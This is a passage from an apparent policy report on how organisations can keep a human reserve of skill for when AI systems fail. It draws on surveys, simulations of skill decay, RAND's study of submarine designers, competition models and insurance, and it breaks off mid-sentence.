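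Several respondents described losing skills, or failing to gain them. One had started asking AI to explain difficult arguments and found it harder each time to work through a paper alone. Another got stuck less often with AI's suggestions but had missed obvious ideas that AI didn't suggest. Some comments were more positive. One respondent was glad to get quick answers without waiting for an adviser, and another was excited to have solved a few research questions with AI.

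Competition makes it hard to avoid using AI. One doctoral student avoided it to protect their development, while students who used it published more and looked stronger to employers. Another respondent would have preferred never to use AI in mathematics but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who used it. Of the respondents with an AI subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves.

### Rewarding understanding instead of output

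In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, arguing that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a stand-in for it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say they require this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public.

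A video is a weak test of understanding because an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote. But the conference had 1,665 submissions on its public list in November, about twice as many as in earlier years, so its reviewers could hardly interview every author. An employer with a shortlist of six can ask questions that candidates haven't prepared for. Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to do this. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 and at most three from then onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them.

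Etingof and Gerovitch, of MIT, would extend this to graduate education, giving more weight to talks, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. These changes could matter more than banning AI, because they change what ambitious students have a reason to practise. Students who need ten papers to get a job will use AI to write them, but they would have to learn the mathematics if they instead expected two hours of questions about three papers. These proposals are only months old, so nobody knows whether they will produce better mathematicians.

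They also leave open whether someone can understand mathematics deeply without ever discovering any. Etingof (2026) advises students to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI, which would produce people who can follow and explain an AI-generated proof. But one survey respondent compared such a proof to a bridge between two peaks, which a person can cross safely without ever learning why it had to be there. If this comparison is right, oral examinations should include some new problems for candidates to attempt themselves, even if they solve only part of them.

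### Which skills people can afford to lose

Some doctors think the worry about beginners is exaggerated. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio. When younger surgeons began training in keyhole and robotic surgery, Chehade feared they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

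This is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it depends on the new technology becoming able to handle its own failures. During those years, hospitals also had older surgeons who could still operate the traditional way. And a surgeon using a robot still has to know anatomy and decide what to do, whereas AI can take over those decisions.

*Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* accepts that fracture-finding software may give trainees less direct experience of reading X-rays, but compares the software to the calculator, which it says ultimately strengthened students' mathematics. Radiologists who supervise this software need to catch its mistakes, which calculator users rarely have to do because a calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to the sum entered.

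Desai, who wants to protect trainees, agrees that some skills can be lost. Paediatricians are probably worse than they used to be at working out which vaccinations a child is due, because computers do it well. Many young doctors have never written an order on paper, and hospitals now have to teach them how in case the computers fail. Desai does not claim to know which skills people should keep.

One way to decide which skills to maintain is to compare how long people would take to learn each one with how long they could wait. A printed card can remind a doctor that a paper order needs a dose, a route and a frequency, so a hospital can let that skill fade and teach it again quickly. But learning to recognise which child with asthma is in danger takes years and hundreds of patients, and a card cannot replace that experience when a child needs help within minutes. Similarly, the utility's dispatchers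 could look up how to fill in a switching log, but could not learn to balance the network during a blackout.

A skill that nobody will use at work may still be worth teaching if a more important skill depends on it. A mathematics student who works through routine proofs, for example, is learning to notice when a step doesn't follow. A profession can also let most of its members lose a skill while paying a few to keep it, provided those few can reach a problem in time.

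### Whether AI could train experts faster

AI might also repair some of the damage by teaching beginners. *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*, a paper on radiotherapy, predicts that simulation and immediate feedback will make trainees depend less on how many patients they happen to see. It still describes clinical experience and human mentors as essential. Rousse and Scapini likewise propose an apprenticeship in which beginners use AI under a mentor's guidance, in ways that build their judgement instead of replacing it.

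Desai tried this with a conversation that doctors find difficult, giving bad news to a parent. He had ChatGPT play the mother of a child in hospital, told it how to react, and asked it to grade him afterwards against a published guide to such conversations. He found the exercise remarkably effective, and a trainee could repeat it many times without upsetting a real parent. The utility could similarly use AI to invent rare network faults for a young dispatcher to solve by hand.

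There is little evidence so far that such teaching improves unaided work. The guided AI tutor in the school mathematics experiment did not raise students' exam scores, but it did not lower them either, which suggests that a well-designed tutor need not do harm.

In the stock example, if AI cut the training time from ten years to five, a profession that noticed its shortage could recover five years earlier. But the profession would still shrink towards 500 experts if employers took on only 20 beginners a year. An AI tutor could prevent that only if it made training cheap enough for somebody to pay for the other 20.

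## How large a human reserve must be and what it costs

An organisation's human reserve needs enough skill to last until new people finish training, but not so much that the organisation pays experts to be ready for failures that cheaper precautions would have covered.

### The smallest reserve that lasts until help arrives

In Gan and Gan's accounting, the survival rate, *q*, determines how much of one period's capability remains in the next, before practice and training add to it. The training lag, *L*, is the number of periods before new training adds usable capability.

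Suppose the imaginary power utility loses the AI that checks its software updates and starts training more reviewers that day. If *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 4, the existing reviewers have to cover the current period and the next three by themselves. A team that is only just good enough at the start falls to 90, then 81, then 73 percent of the required capability. To be good enough in the fourth period, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372, times the requirement. The general rule is:

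starting capability ≥ required capability × *q*^−(*L*−1)

The multiplier rises steeply when skills fade fast and training is slow, as the author's arithmetic from this formula shows:

| Survival rate per period | Lag of 2 periods | 4 periods | 8 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 | 3.19 |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 3.12 | 5.98 |

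The same calculation works for headcount if *q* also accounts for people who leave. Say the utility needs 20 practised dispatchers to staff four desks day and night. It loses 10 percent of that capacity a year to retirement and fading skill, and a new dispatcher takes four years to become useful. The utility should then have 28 when the AI fails.

People already in training reduce the surplus needed at the start, but only if they finish training in time. In the example with a multiplier of 1.372, the utility could start with no surplus if new reviewers added 0.1 of the required capability every period, because they would replace exactly what the team lost. If one class instead added 0.3 in the fourth period, the existing team would have to meet the requirement through the third, so the utility would need to start with 1.235 times the requirement.

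The formula also assumes that people get no useful practice during the emergency. This is too pessimistic for dispatchers, who practise whenever they run the network by hand. It is more accurate for the engineers who could rebuild the control system, because manual operation doesn't exercise their skills. If the failure ends before the new training takes effect, the reserve only has to last as long as the failure.

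An organisation can estimate *q* by testing the same reviewers before and after a period without practice. The time trainees take to become competent is a cautious estimate of *L*, because some will be useful sooner.

The required capability depends on the detection floor, which is the minimum share of errors people must catch whenever they lose the automated checker. Gan and Gan measure capability in units based on d′, the index of how well reviewers tell faulty updates from sound ones. The table uses their requirements at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The author calculated the starting figures for a survival rate of 0.9 and a lag of four periods.

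| Detection floor | Capability required | Capability needed at the start | Errors people must catch at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 3.37 | 60% |
| 90% | 8.31 | 11.40 | 96% |
| 99% | 15.5 | 21.3 | 99.9% |

Raising the floor from 50 to 90 percent more than triples the capability the organisation must maintain. People alone may be unable to meet a floor of 99 percent, however much the organisation spends.

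### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. The three simulated organisations differed only in the quality of their automated checker. Every period, each one chose how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much separate training to buy, aiming to minimise the combined cost of this upkeep and of the errors that got through. Reviewers lost 15 percent of their capability each period unless practice or training replaced it, and the checker was unavailable in 20 percent of periods.

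| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In simulation, detection is 86.8 percent with the weakest checker and 99.3 percent with the best while the checker works. When the checker first fails, detection falls to 75.0 percent with the weakest and 21.5 percent with the best. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6 percent, so most of the expertise has gone by the time the best checker fails. Nobody has measured such failure rates in a real organisation.

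The organisation with the best checker drops practice because the checker already catches nearly every error. A little more human skill would prevent very few errors, but practice costs as much as before. The organisation still buys a small amount of training because, in the model, the first hours of training build skill more cheaply than routine practice does.

The managers in the simulation know that skills fade, and they bear the full harm of every missed error. A real organisation could therefore end up with a weak reserve even if its managers fully understood the risk.

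The result depends on the checker being a substitute for people. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, so improving them could give an organisation more reason to keep experts. In Gan and Gan's model, this can happen when the checker is weak and the organisation tolerates very few false alarms.

The sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction, because Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters for illustration. The 21.5 percent is also a worst case, after a long spell without failure. The organisation with the best checker caught 28.2 percent of errors in the first period, averaged over all simulated interruptions. But the simulation lets new training take effect in the next period, so its organisations recover faster than a profession that needs years to train an expert.

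### Expected loss and detection floors

Over the long run, the simulated organisation with the best checker missed 8.8 percent of all errors, while the one with the weakest checker missed 15.0 percent. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker did worse, missing 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. A manager who wanted to minimise expected loss would still choose the best checker and accept the thin reserve.

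Expected loss is the harm from an event multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely interruption gets little weight. A detection floor applies in full whenever the interruption happens, however unlikely it was. The two rules can therefore require different amounts of skill, even in an organisation that counts every loss.

Expected loss is a reasonable guide for a software firm that reviews thousands of minor updates, because many good weeks offset a bad one. It is harder for the utility to use, because a blackout that shuts down a city's hospitals can't be averaged out. The utility could in principle still minimise expected loss by assigning a large enough loss to the blackout, but it would also have to know how often its checker will fail and for how long. An organisation can seldom learn that about rare events from its own history.

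A floor does not require those estimates. It also still works if errors become more common during an interruption, for example because the update that disabled the checker also introduced other faults. But somebody has to choose the floor without weighing how likely the interruption is, and may spend a lot on protection that nobody uses.

Gan and Gan calculated what a 50 percent floor would add to each organisation's costs, which include both upkeep and the expected harm from missed errors:

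| Checker | Cost per period without a floor | Extra cost of a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.203 | 0 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The organisations with the two less capable checkers already keep enough skill, so the floor costs them nothing. With the best checker, the floor raises the total cost by about 15 percent to 0.807, which is still a third less than the total with the middle checker. In this example, an organisation that moved from the middle checker to the best one could meet the floor with about a fifth of its savings. These figures assume that the organisation bears all the harm from its errors. One that bears only part of the harm would keep less skill, so the floor would cost it more.

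The length of failures matters as well as their frequency. Two checkers might each be unavailable 20 percent of the time, one in many brief failures and the other in a few long ones. When failures are long, a checker that is down in one period is likely to be down in the next, so the organisation has more reason to start rebuilding skill at once. In the simulation, a first unit of skill was worth 4.38 during a long failure and 1.98 while the checker was working. When each period's failures were independent of the last, it was worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. An organisation planning a reserve therefore needs to know how long failures are likely to last, as well as whether a supplier promises 99 percent availability.

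### How much practice preserves skill

*The enrichment paradox* simulates a rule that makes people do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. It follows 100 people for 200 steps. At each step, a person either does a task, which builds skill, or hands it to AI, which lets skill fade. People hand over more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them do the same. On a scale where 1 is full human competence, the AI's capability is 0.9 and people start at about 0.8 on average. The AI fails at random in 5 percent of steps.

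| Share of tasks done without AI | Average capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasises that a 20 percent practice requirement preserves 92 percent more capability than no requirement, which is correct, but both amounts are low. In its model, people who practised 20 percent of the time ended with less than 40 percent of their starting capability, and those who practised 40 percent of the time also ended well below where they started. If the model were accurate, an organisation that wanted its experts to keep their present ability would need far more practice than one day a week.

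The exact numbers are doubtful because the model relies on uncertain rates of forgetting and counts every unaided task as equally useful. A dispatcher probably learns more from one rare fault than from a hundred ordinary switching operations, so well-designed practice might preserve more skill in less time.

The simulated AI is also weaker than current systems. By the paper's measure, which averages scores on four professional tests, each capped at human-expert level, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had already reached 0.96 in April 2025. In a related simulation without required practice, raising the AI's capability from 0.90 to 0.95 reduced people's final capability from 0.162 to 0.045. The paper describes the threshold at which skill collapses, about 0.85, as a hypothesis that follows from the model and that nobody has yet observed.

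### Wages, lost output and the wording of the rule

The most obvious cost of a reserve is paying people for their time, but their employer also pays for benefits, offices, training and recruitment. In a study of submarine designers by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, keeping one designer or engineer employed during a gap in work cost about $200,000 a year in 2006 dollars, including overheads.

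If those people also have ordinary jobs, practice displaces work they would otherwise have done with AI. How much work is lost depends heavily on whether a practice rule counts hours or tasks. Suppose AI makes a worker *m* times as fast, all tasks are alike, and the rule requires a share *p* of the work to be done by hand.

If *p* is a share of hours, the organisation loses *p*(1 − 1/*m*) of its output, because people still get something done during the hours they work by hand. If *p* is a share of tasks, the labour needed to finish the same work rises to 1 − *p* + *pm* times what it was, because each task done by hand takes *m* times as long. The following figures for a 10 percent rule are the author's arithmetic:

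| Rule | AI makes staff 10 times as fast | AI makes staff 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of hours by hand | Output falls by 9% | Output falls by 9.8% |
| 10% of tasks by hand | Labour rises to 1.9 times | Labour rises to 5.9 times |

The two rules sound almost the same, but the task rule could multiply the wage bill by nearly six, while the other reduces output by a tenth at most. The cost of the task rule also keeps growing as AI improves. If a regulator introduced it when AI doubled people's speed, it would require 10 percent more labour. If the wording then stayed the same, the rule would become unaffordable a few years later, and firms would press for its repeal.

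A rule that sets hours of manual work keeps each person's practice constant. A dispatcher who works by hand for four hours a week gets the same practice whether AI makes people 10 or 50 times as fast. But as AI gets faster, those hours cover a smaller share of the organisation's work. If people work by hand for 10 percent of their hours, they do about one task in 90 by hand when AI makes them 10 times as fast, and about one in 450 when it makes them 50 times as fast. An hours rule is therefore a good way to keep people skilled, but a poor way to ensure that they check a substantial share of what AI produces.

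The practice simulation treats a share of tasks as if it were the same share of working time. It requires people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI and describes this as one AI-free day in five. If AI made people 10 times as fast, doing 20 percent of tasks by hand would take about 71 percent of their working time. The paper also estimates that people lose about 20 percent of their productivity on AI-free days, which would be right only if AI made them 1.25 times as fast. If AI made them 10 times as fast, they would lose 90 percent of a normal day's output.

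### Worse results, equipment and costs that firms leave out

People may get worse results while they practise without AI, and this may harm others. In the US Veterans Health Administration trial, AI raised adenoma detection by about five percentage points. If doctors there did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, they would find an adenoma in about five fewer patients per thousand. A hospital can avoid much of this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or by having AI review the recording after the doctor has finished. The utility's reviewers can also record their own findings on an update before the AI checks it. This takes extra time, but the patient or customer still benefits from the AI.

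The reserve also needs equipment that works without AI, such as simulators, printed diagrams, spare parts and old software tools. RAND expected little expense of this kind for submarine designers. Their employers could easily close offices during a gap in design work, and design software changes so often that RAND saw no point in preserving an old version. A human reserve, by contrast, may need to preserve old versions because each new one is likely to have more AI built in.

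An organisation should weigh these costs against the losses that a reserve might prevent, which firms often leave out when they decide to automate. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) identifies four such losses: staff take unwritten knowledge with them when they leave, the organisation has fewer people to fall back on when AI fails, regulators may later require it to restore human oversight, and the public may trust it less.

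Researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory propose scoring each risk from 0 to 1 before automating a job. If the score for lost knowledge or lost resilience reaches 0.70, the organisation keeps the human role. They also track how much of a whole process AI has taken over, because a series of individually sensible decisions can leave nobody able to run it. Their method issues a warning when AI handles at least 80 percent of the working time in a process, unless a regulation requires a person at one of the steps. The weights and thresholds are the researchers' own judgements, so the method prompts managers to consider these losses but does not measure them.

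### Keeping submarine designers or rebuilding the team

In 2005, for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, the US Navy was about to have no new class to design, possibly for several years. It asked RAND whether the shipyards should keep designers they did not need during the gap or let them go and hire again later.

RAND assumed that the next design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work, as the previous class had. It modeled the workforce quarter by quarter. In the model, a yard that let people go later had to recruit and train replacements, who worked more slowly at first and took up experienced colleagues' time. This delayed the work, and RAND assumed that each 1 percent of delay added 1 percent to the cost.

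| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest number of designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping the surplus staff during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost if the yard keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if the yard lets them go and rebuilds | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping them | 10% | 36% |
| Delay if the yard rebuilds | about 3 years | about 7 years |

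At both yards, keeping designers was cheaper than rebuilding the workforce later, even though the designers would have had too little to do. The difference was larger at Newport News, partly because it had less other work for its designers and so would have had to rebuild from a smaller base.

Starting the new design a few years earlier or later barely changed the best size for the reserve, although each year of delay added about $100 million to the cost at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport News. Changing the amount of design work by 30 percent changed the number of people to keep by roughly the same proportion. At Electric Boat, keeping a core of more than about 1,400 people would have cost more than letting people go and rebuilding.

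The shipyards supplied the study's data on hiring, training and productivity, and they stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff. RAND cautioned that its estimates were better for comparing options than for setting budgets.

More importantly, the Navy was almost certain to need another submarine, whereas an organisation that keeps a human reserve may never lose its AI. By RAND's figures, spending $600 million on surplus staff at Electric Boat would have made the later design about $1 billion cheaper. Keeping the staff would therefore have saved money on average only if the probability of a new design was above about 60 percent. At Newport News, $900 million would have saved about $3 billion, so the break-even probability was about 30 percent. These probabilities are this report's own calculation from RAND's rounded totals, and they leave out the value of avoiding delays of three to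 seven years. A utility could not wait that long for people who can run its network, so it has a stronger reason to keep them than the savings alone would give it.

RAND was also concerned about what surplus designers would work on. They could improve the existing class, design conventional submarines, work on other ships, help allies, or design submarines that nobody intended to build. RAND doubted that even a combination of these would maintain their skills as well as a real new design would. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency at designing new ones.

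RAND preferred to start the next design early, in 2009, and spread the same work over 20 years. The designers would then have had real work during the gap, and the total cost would have fallen to $2.9 billion at either yard. RAND acknowledged that a longer project would add five years of overheads and give the Navy more opportunities to change its mind, and that parts of the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea. An organisation that uses AI could similarly give its experts a useful project to do without AI, such as writing and maintaining the small readable core of the utility's control software.

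Keeping a reserve in two places costs more. Splitting the design equally between the two yards would have cost 9 percent more than giving it all to Electric Boat, or 37 percent more if coordination problems added a quarter to the work. But the Navy would still have had a second team if one yard left the business.

In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) put the cost of keeping the Navy's own specialists at its Carderock research centre at $30 million to $35 million a year, on top of the cost of the shipyards. Two years earlier, in *The United Kingdom’s Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1*, Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005) had similarly recommended that Britain keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen through periods of low demand.

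### Cheaper substitutes for human skill

Human skill is only one way to cope with losing an automated checker. Gan and Gan point out that the human reserve can be small or even unnecessary if other protection is available in time.

In Gan and Gan's model, evidence from independent sources adds up, so people need less skill when a second checker backs them up. To catch 90 percent of errors at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, people working alone need a capability of 8.31. If the utility had a backup as good as the middle checker in the simulation, they would need only 2.06. This reduction disappears if both checkers fail together or miss the same errors.

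During an interruption, reviewers can accept more false alarms by holding back any update that looks doubtful. In the simulation, allowing false alarms on 20 percent of sound updates instead of 5 percent raised the weakest reserve's detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no extra skill. It also cut the capability needed for a 90 percent floor from 8.31 to 4.26. The utility could probably tolerate the extra false alarms for a few weeks. A cancer screening service would find them much harder to tolerate, because each one means a worried patient and another test.

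**Delaying or suspending the work.** If the utility's AI checker fails but its control software still runs, the utility can stop installing updates and keep using last week's version. It then needs no one to review updates without AI until one becomes urgent, for instance because attackers have found a flaw in the version it is running. If the control software fails, the utility can't wait, because customers need electricity immediately. So the utility might keep a large reserve of dispatchers and a much smaller one of reviewers.

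An organisation can shorten the time its own reserve has to last by arranging for qualified people to come from elsewhere. If outside reviewers could start work after two periods instead of four, the multiplier in the first example would fall from 1.372 to 1.11. The arrangement has to specify who would come and whom else they have promised to help.

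## Whether competition lets an institution keep a human reserve

An organisation may know how large a human reserve it needs and be able to afford it, but still give it up because a rival has given up its own.

### The case that competition removes the reserve

The pessimistic argument is that organisations that keep a human reserve lose business to those that don't, because an organisation that drops its reserve immediately saves money and works faster, while the resulting losses are rare, come late and fall largely on other people.

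*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument about the economy, culture and government. It argues that people could lose influence over all three without any AI system seizing power, because AI would become a better and cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. Decision-makers would face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who gave way would eventually displace those who resisted.

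They give several reasons why firms would do this. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would be slower than their rivals. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for people, but have few equivalent obligations for AI.

Their last reason, "anticipatory disinvestment", matters most for a reserve. Firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. At the imaginary power utility, a 22-year-old who expects AI to run every control room by 2035 has little reason to spend years learning to balance a network by hand. The resulting shortage of dispatchers gives the utility another reason to rely on AI.

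A simple game with invented numbers shows how two firms could end up without reserves even though both would be better off with them. Suppose two firms check software for banks, and each earns 100 a year before paying for a reserve, which costs 10. Each year, there is a 5 percent chance that a firm's AI fails badly. A failure does no harm if the firm has a reserve, but does 800 in harm if it doesn't. The firm pays 240 of that, and its customers and the public bear the rest. Going without a reserve therefore costs the firm 12 a year on average. If only one firm drops its reserve, it can cut its prices and take business worth 15 from the other.

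| One firm's average yearly profit | Rival keeps its reserve | Rival drops its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its reserve | 90 | 75 |
| Firm drops its reserve | 103 | 88 |

Each firm earns 13 more by dropping its reserve, whatever its rival does. But if both drop their reserves, each earns 88 instead of 90 and also exposes other people to an average of 28 a year in harm. If customers didn't move between the firms, both would keep their reserves, because a reserve costs 10 and saves the firm 12.

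Because failures are rare, the firm without a reserve looks even better in most years. In a year without a failure it earns 115, while a rival that has kept its reserve earns 75. After six such years it is 240 ahead, enough to pay its whole share of one failure. The chance of going six years without a failure is about 74 percent. By then the rival may have closed or given up its reserve too.

### Why competition might not remove it

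Firms that compete for many years could do better than the table suggests. Suppose each firm keeps its reserve as long as the other does, and drops it permanently if the other drops its own. The firm that drops first gains 13 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it is better off keeping its reserve if it values next year's profit at more than about 87 percent of this year's. But this works only if each firm can tell what the other has done, and a rival that cuts its prices might have either dropped its reserve or bought a better AI. In an industry with ten firms, one impatient firm could also drop its reserve and lead the others to do the same.

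Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's place in ordinary production and decisions, where a slower human could hold up everything else. A reserve can involve far fewer people. A firm can give AI all its routine work and still pay a few people to practise, and the extra cost may be too small for a rival to exploit.

Some organisations also face little direct competition. The imaginary utility owns the only power lines in its area, so its customers cannot switch to a cheaper network. Its decision to keep a reserve depends more on whether its regulator lets it recover the cost through customers' bills than on competition. A company that reviews software for clients around the world is much more exposed to rivals.

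### Managers who see the loss coming

An organisation may let skill decline even if it has no rivals and knows exactly what will happen. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's job to do with AI. AI raises output immediately, but the worker's skill gradually falls towards a level set by how much they still practise. In the model, a worker who uses AI for half the work eventually has half their potential skill.

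Suppose an expert produces 1 unit a year without AI, and the decision-maker discounts the future at 10 percent a year. In Caosun and Aral's model, for one set of values for the AI's usefulness and the speed of forgetting, the best plan is to use AI for 12.5 percent of the work. Output rises at once to 1.11, then falls as skill fades, drops below 1 after about seven years, and settles at 0.98. The decision-maker foresees this and still adopts the AI, because the early gains are worth more to them than the later losses.

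The loss is larger when the person deciding how much AI to use will leave before it occurs. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years uses AI for 26 percent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent. The worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential under the manager's plan and 86 percent under the worker's own. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off over their career than if the firm had never adopted AI.

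These horizons also matter in the two-firm game. Next year's profit is worth about 90 percent of this year's at the worker's discount rate, which is enough to make keeping the reserve worthwhile, but only about 72 percent at the manager's rate. Two firms could therefore lose their reserves because their managers don't expect to stay long, even if both firms would survive long enough to be worse off as a result.

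Beginners may lose the most. Caosun and Aral find that when AI substitutes strongly enough for skill, workers who start above a certain skill level reach their full potential, while those who start below it end up with no skill. That level is higher under a manager with a shorter time horizon, so a small difference in management could decide whether a young dispatcher becomes an expert.

A manager could read an organisation's ordinary accounts correctly and still miss the loss of capability, because the accounts have no line for it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the model from one worker to a whole organisation and finds that wage savings rise in every version, whether or not the organisation is still producing new experts. At the manager's discount rate, those savings are worth more than ten times the measurable cost of lost adaptability, unless the organisation runs apprenticeships.

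An organisation that doesn't bear all the harm it causes has even less reason to keep skilled people. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the middle checker, an organisation that bore all the harm from missed errors kept a human capability of 2.46, while one that bore 30 percent kept 0.57. When the checker first failed, reviewers at the first organisation caught 50 percent of errors and those at the second caught 23 percent. An organisation that bore less than about 3 to 6 percent of the harm, depending on how long failures lasted, never invested in skill.

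The sizes of these effects depend on parameters the researchers chose for illustration. Caosun and Aral's model also leaves out AI failures, so skill has no value as a fallback. Including failures would give the decision-maker a reason to preserve more skill.

### When skilled workers can leave

Competition for workers affects a reserve differently from competition for customers. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that a firm in a competitive labour market will not pay for training that is equally useful elsewhere. Once trained, a worker can demand the full value of the skill from any employer, so the firm never recovers its money. Workers instead pay for the training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn.

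Becker's argument applies less to skills that are useful at only one firm, because the employer and worker share the cost of training. A dispatcher's knowledge of a utility's own substations is partly specific to that utility, which gives it some reason to pay for the training. A bank has less reason to train a reviewer who can find faults in any bank's software, because it is easier for a rival to hire that person. Later economists found that firms may also pay for training that workers can use elsewhere if wages rise more slowly than skill, because the employer then keeps part of the gain.

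Singh and colleagues apply these ideas to a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. The firm decides how much work to leave to each worker. Leaving them more lowers output now but gives the firm a better fallback later. If workers can't go elsewhere, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who learn the most from it and whose wages rise the least. It trains them only up to a target skill level, and gives no practice to anyone who would stay above that level without it. A reserve built this way could have many people who can cope with a failure but few experts.

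If workers can change employers, the firm also has to attract them. Singh and colleagues assume that firms pay standard wages, so a firm competes by offering work that builds skill. This can reverse the pattern, because the firm gives the most practice to people whose skill is just below the AI's. They give up little output by working without the AI, and extra skill is worth more to them in the labour market. Job mobility could therefore help a utility keep its best dispatchers in practice while giving it less reason to train beginners.

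Better AI does not always reduce practice in this model. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how well it performs when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). For a firm whose workers can't leave, greater capability has no effect on practice, and greater reliability reduces it. With mobile workers, greater capability increases practice, because people have more to gain from a job that helps them catch up. Greater reliability can increase or reduce it. In their main example, practice is highest when the AI fails about half the time, so once an AI works most of the time, making it more reliable reduces practice.

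Worker mobility can also lead two identical firms to behave differently. In one example, the first firm gives its workers full practice, while the second gives none and benefits from the skilled people who move to it. The second firm earns 7.732 per worker and the first 7.465, about 3.5 percent less. The first firm still keeps training because it would do even worse if neither firm did. This outcome is better than in the two-firm game above, where both reserves disappear. But the example assumes an AI that fails 72 percent of the time in the first period and 48 percent in the second. It shows that one firm might bear the training cost for both, but not that this would happen with the far more reliable AI that firms use now.

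If workers respond only weakly to the chance to build skill, Singh and colleagues get Becker's result, in which firms whose workers can leave train them no more than a firm whose workers cannot, and usually less.

### What companies are doing

*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives. Half were already seeing employees lose skills, and more than 60 percent expected this to become a material threat within three to five years. But only one company in ten had an organisation-wide strategy or had launched targeted initiatives, and a third had not explicitly discussed the problem.

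Competition may explain why some of these companies have done nothing, but it doesn't easily explain why a third of them have not discussed a human reserve, since a firm that rejects one because its rivals are cheaper has at least considered it. Inattention is easier to fix than competition, so some of these firms might act if somebody measured how well their staff work without AI and showed them the results.

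The survey is small and records executives' impressions, and BCG sells advice on such problems. Other surveys also report concern but do not test skills. IBM (2026) found that 71 percent of human-resources chiefs considered the ability to supervise, check and override AI the most essential skill for their workforce, while only 29 percent of employees ranked judgement as important. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey in which 52 percent of 510 human-resources and training leaders said AI was weakening skills such as communication and collaboration, which are not the skills a utility would need to run its network by hand.

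Companies that have acted have mostly chosen inexpensive measures. Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case studies, design exercises and discussions. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event in which teams have three days to build something without AI. These examples show that competition leaves room for some practice. But neither measure tests whether staff could run the company's services without AI, and three days a year is unlikely to be enough to maintain a difficult skill.

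Managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, assess whether employees can challenge an AI's output. This gives staff a personal reason to stay able to do so, and CNIL has no commercial rival that could gain by dropping the requirement.

### Liability and insurance

In the two-firm game, each firm would keep its reserve if it had to pay at least 500 of the 800 in harm from a failure and nothing else changed. But a firm with only 300 in assets could not pay 500, even if the law required it. Its owners might prefer to risk a failure and let the firm go bankrupt.

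Insurance would provide the money, but it could also remove a firm's incentive to keep a reserve. If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not the firm has a reserve, the firm saves 10 by dropping it.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) examines whether insurance could also help clients tell which firms have kept their skill. When AI writes every report, clients can't judge a firm's people from its reports. The firm could instead promise to pay a large sum if it lets an AI error through. A firm with skilled people expects to pay less often, so it can afford a promise that would be too expensive for a firm without them. Clients will believe the promise only up to the amount the firm and its insurer could pay.

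One might expect more insurance to make such promises more informative, since it lets firms promise more. Bauer shows that it doesn't unless the insurer finds out who has kept the skill. The range of contract values for which one promise can distinguish skilled firms from the rest is, at best, proportional to:

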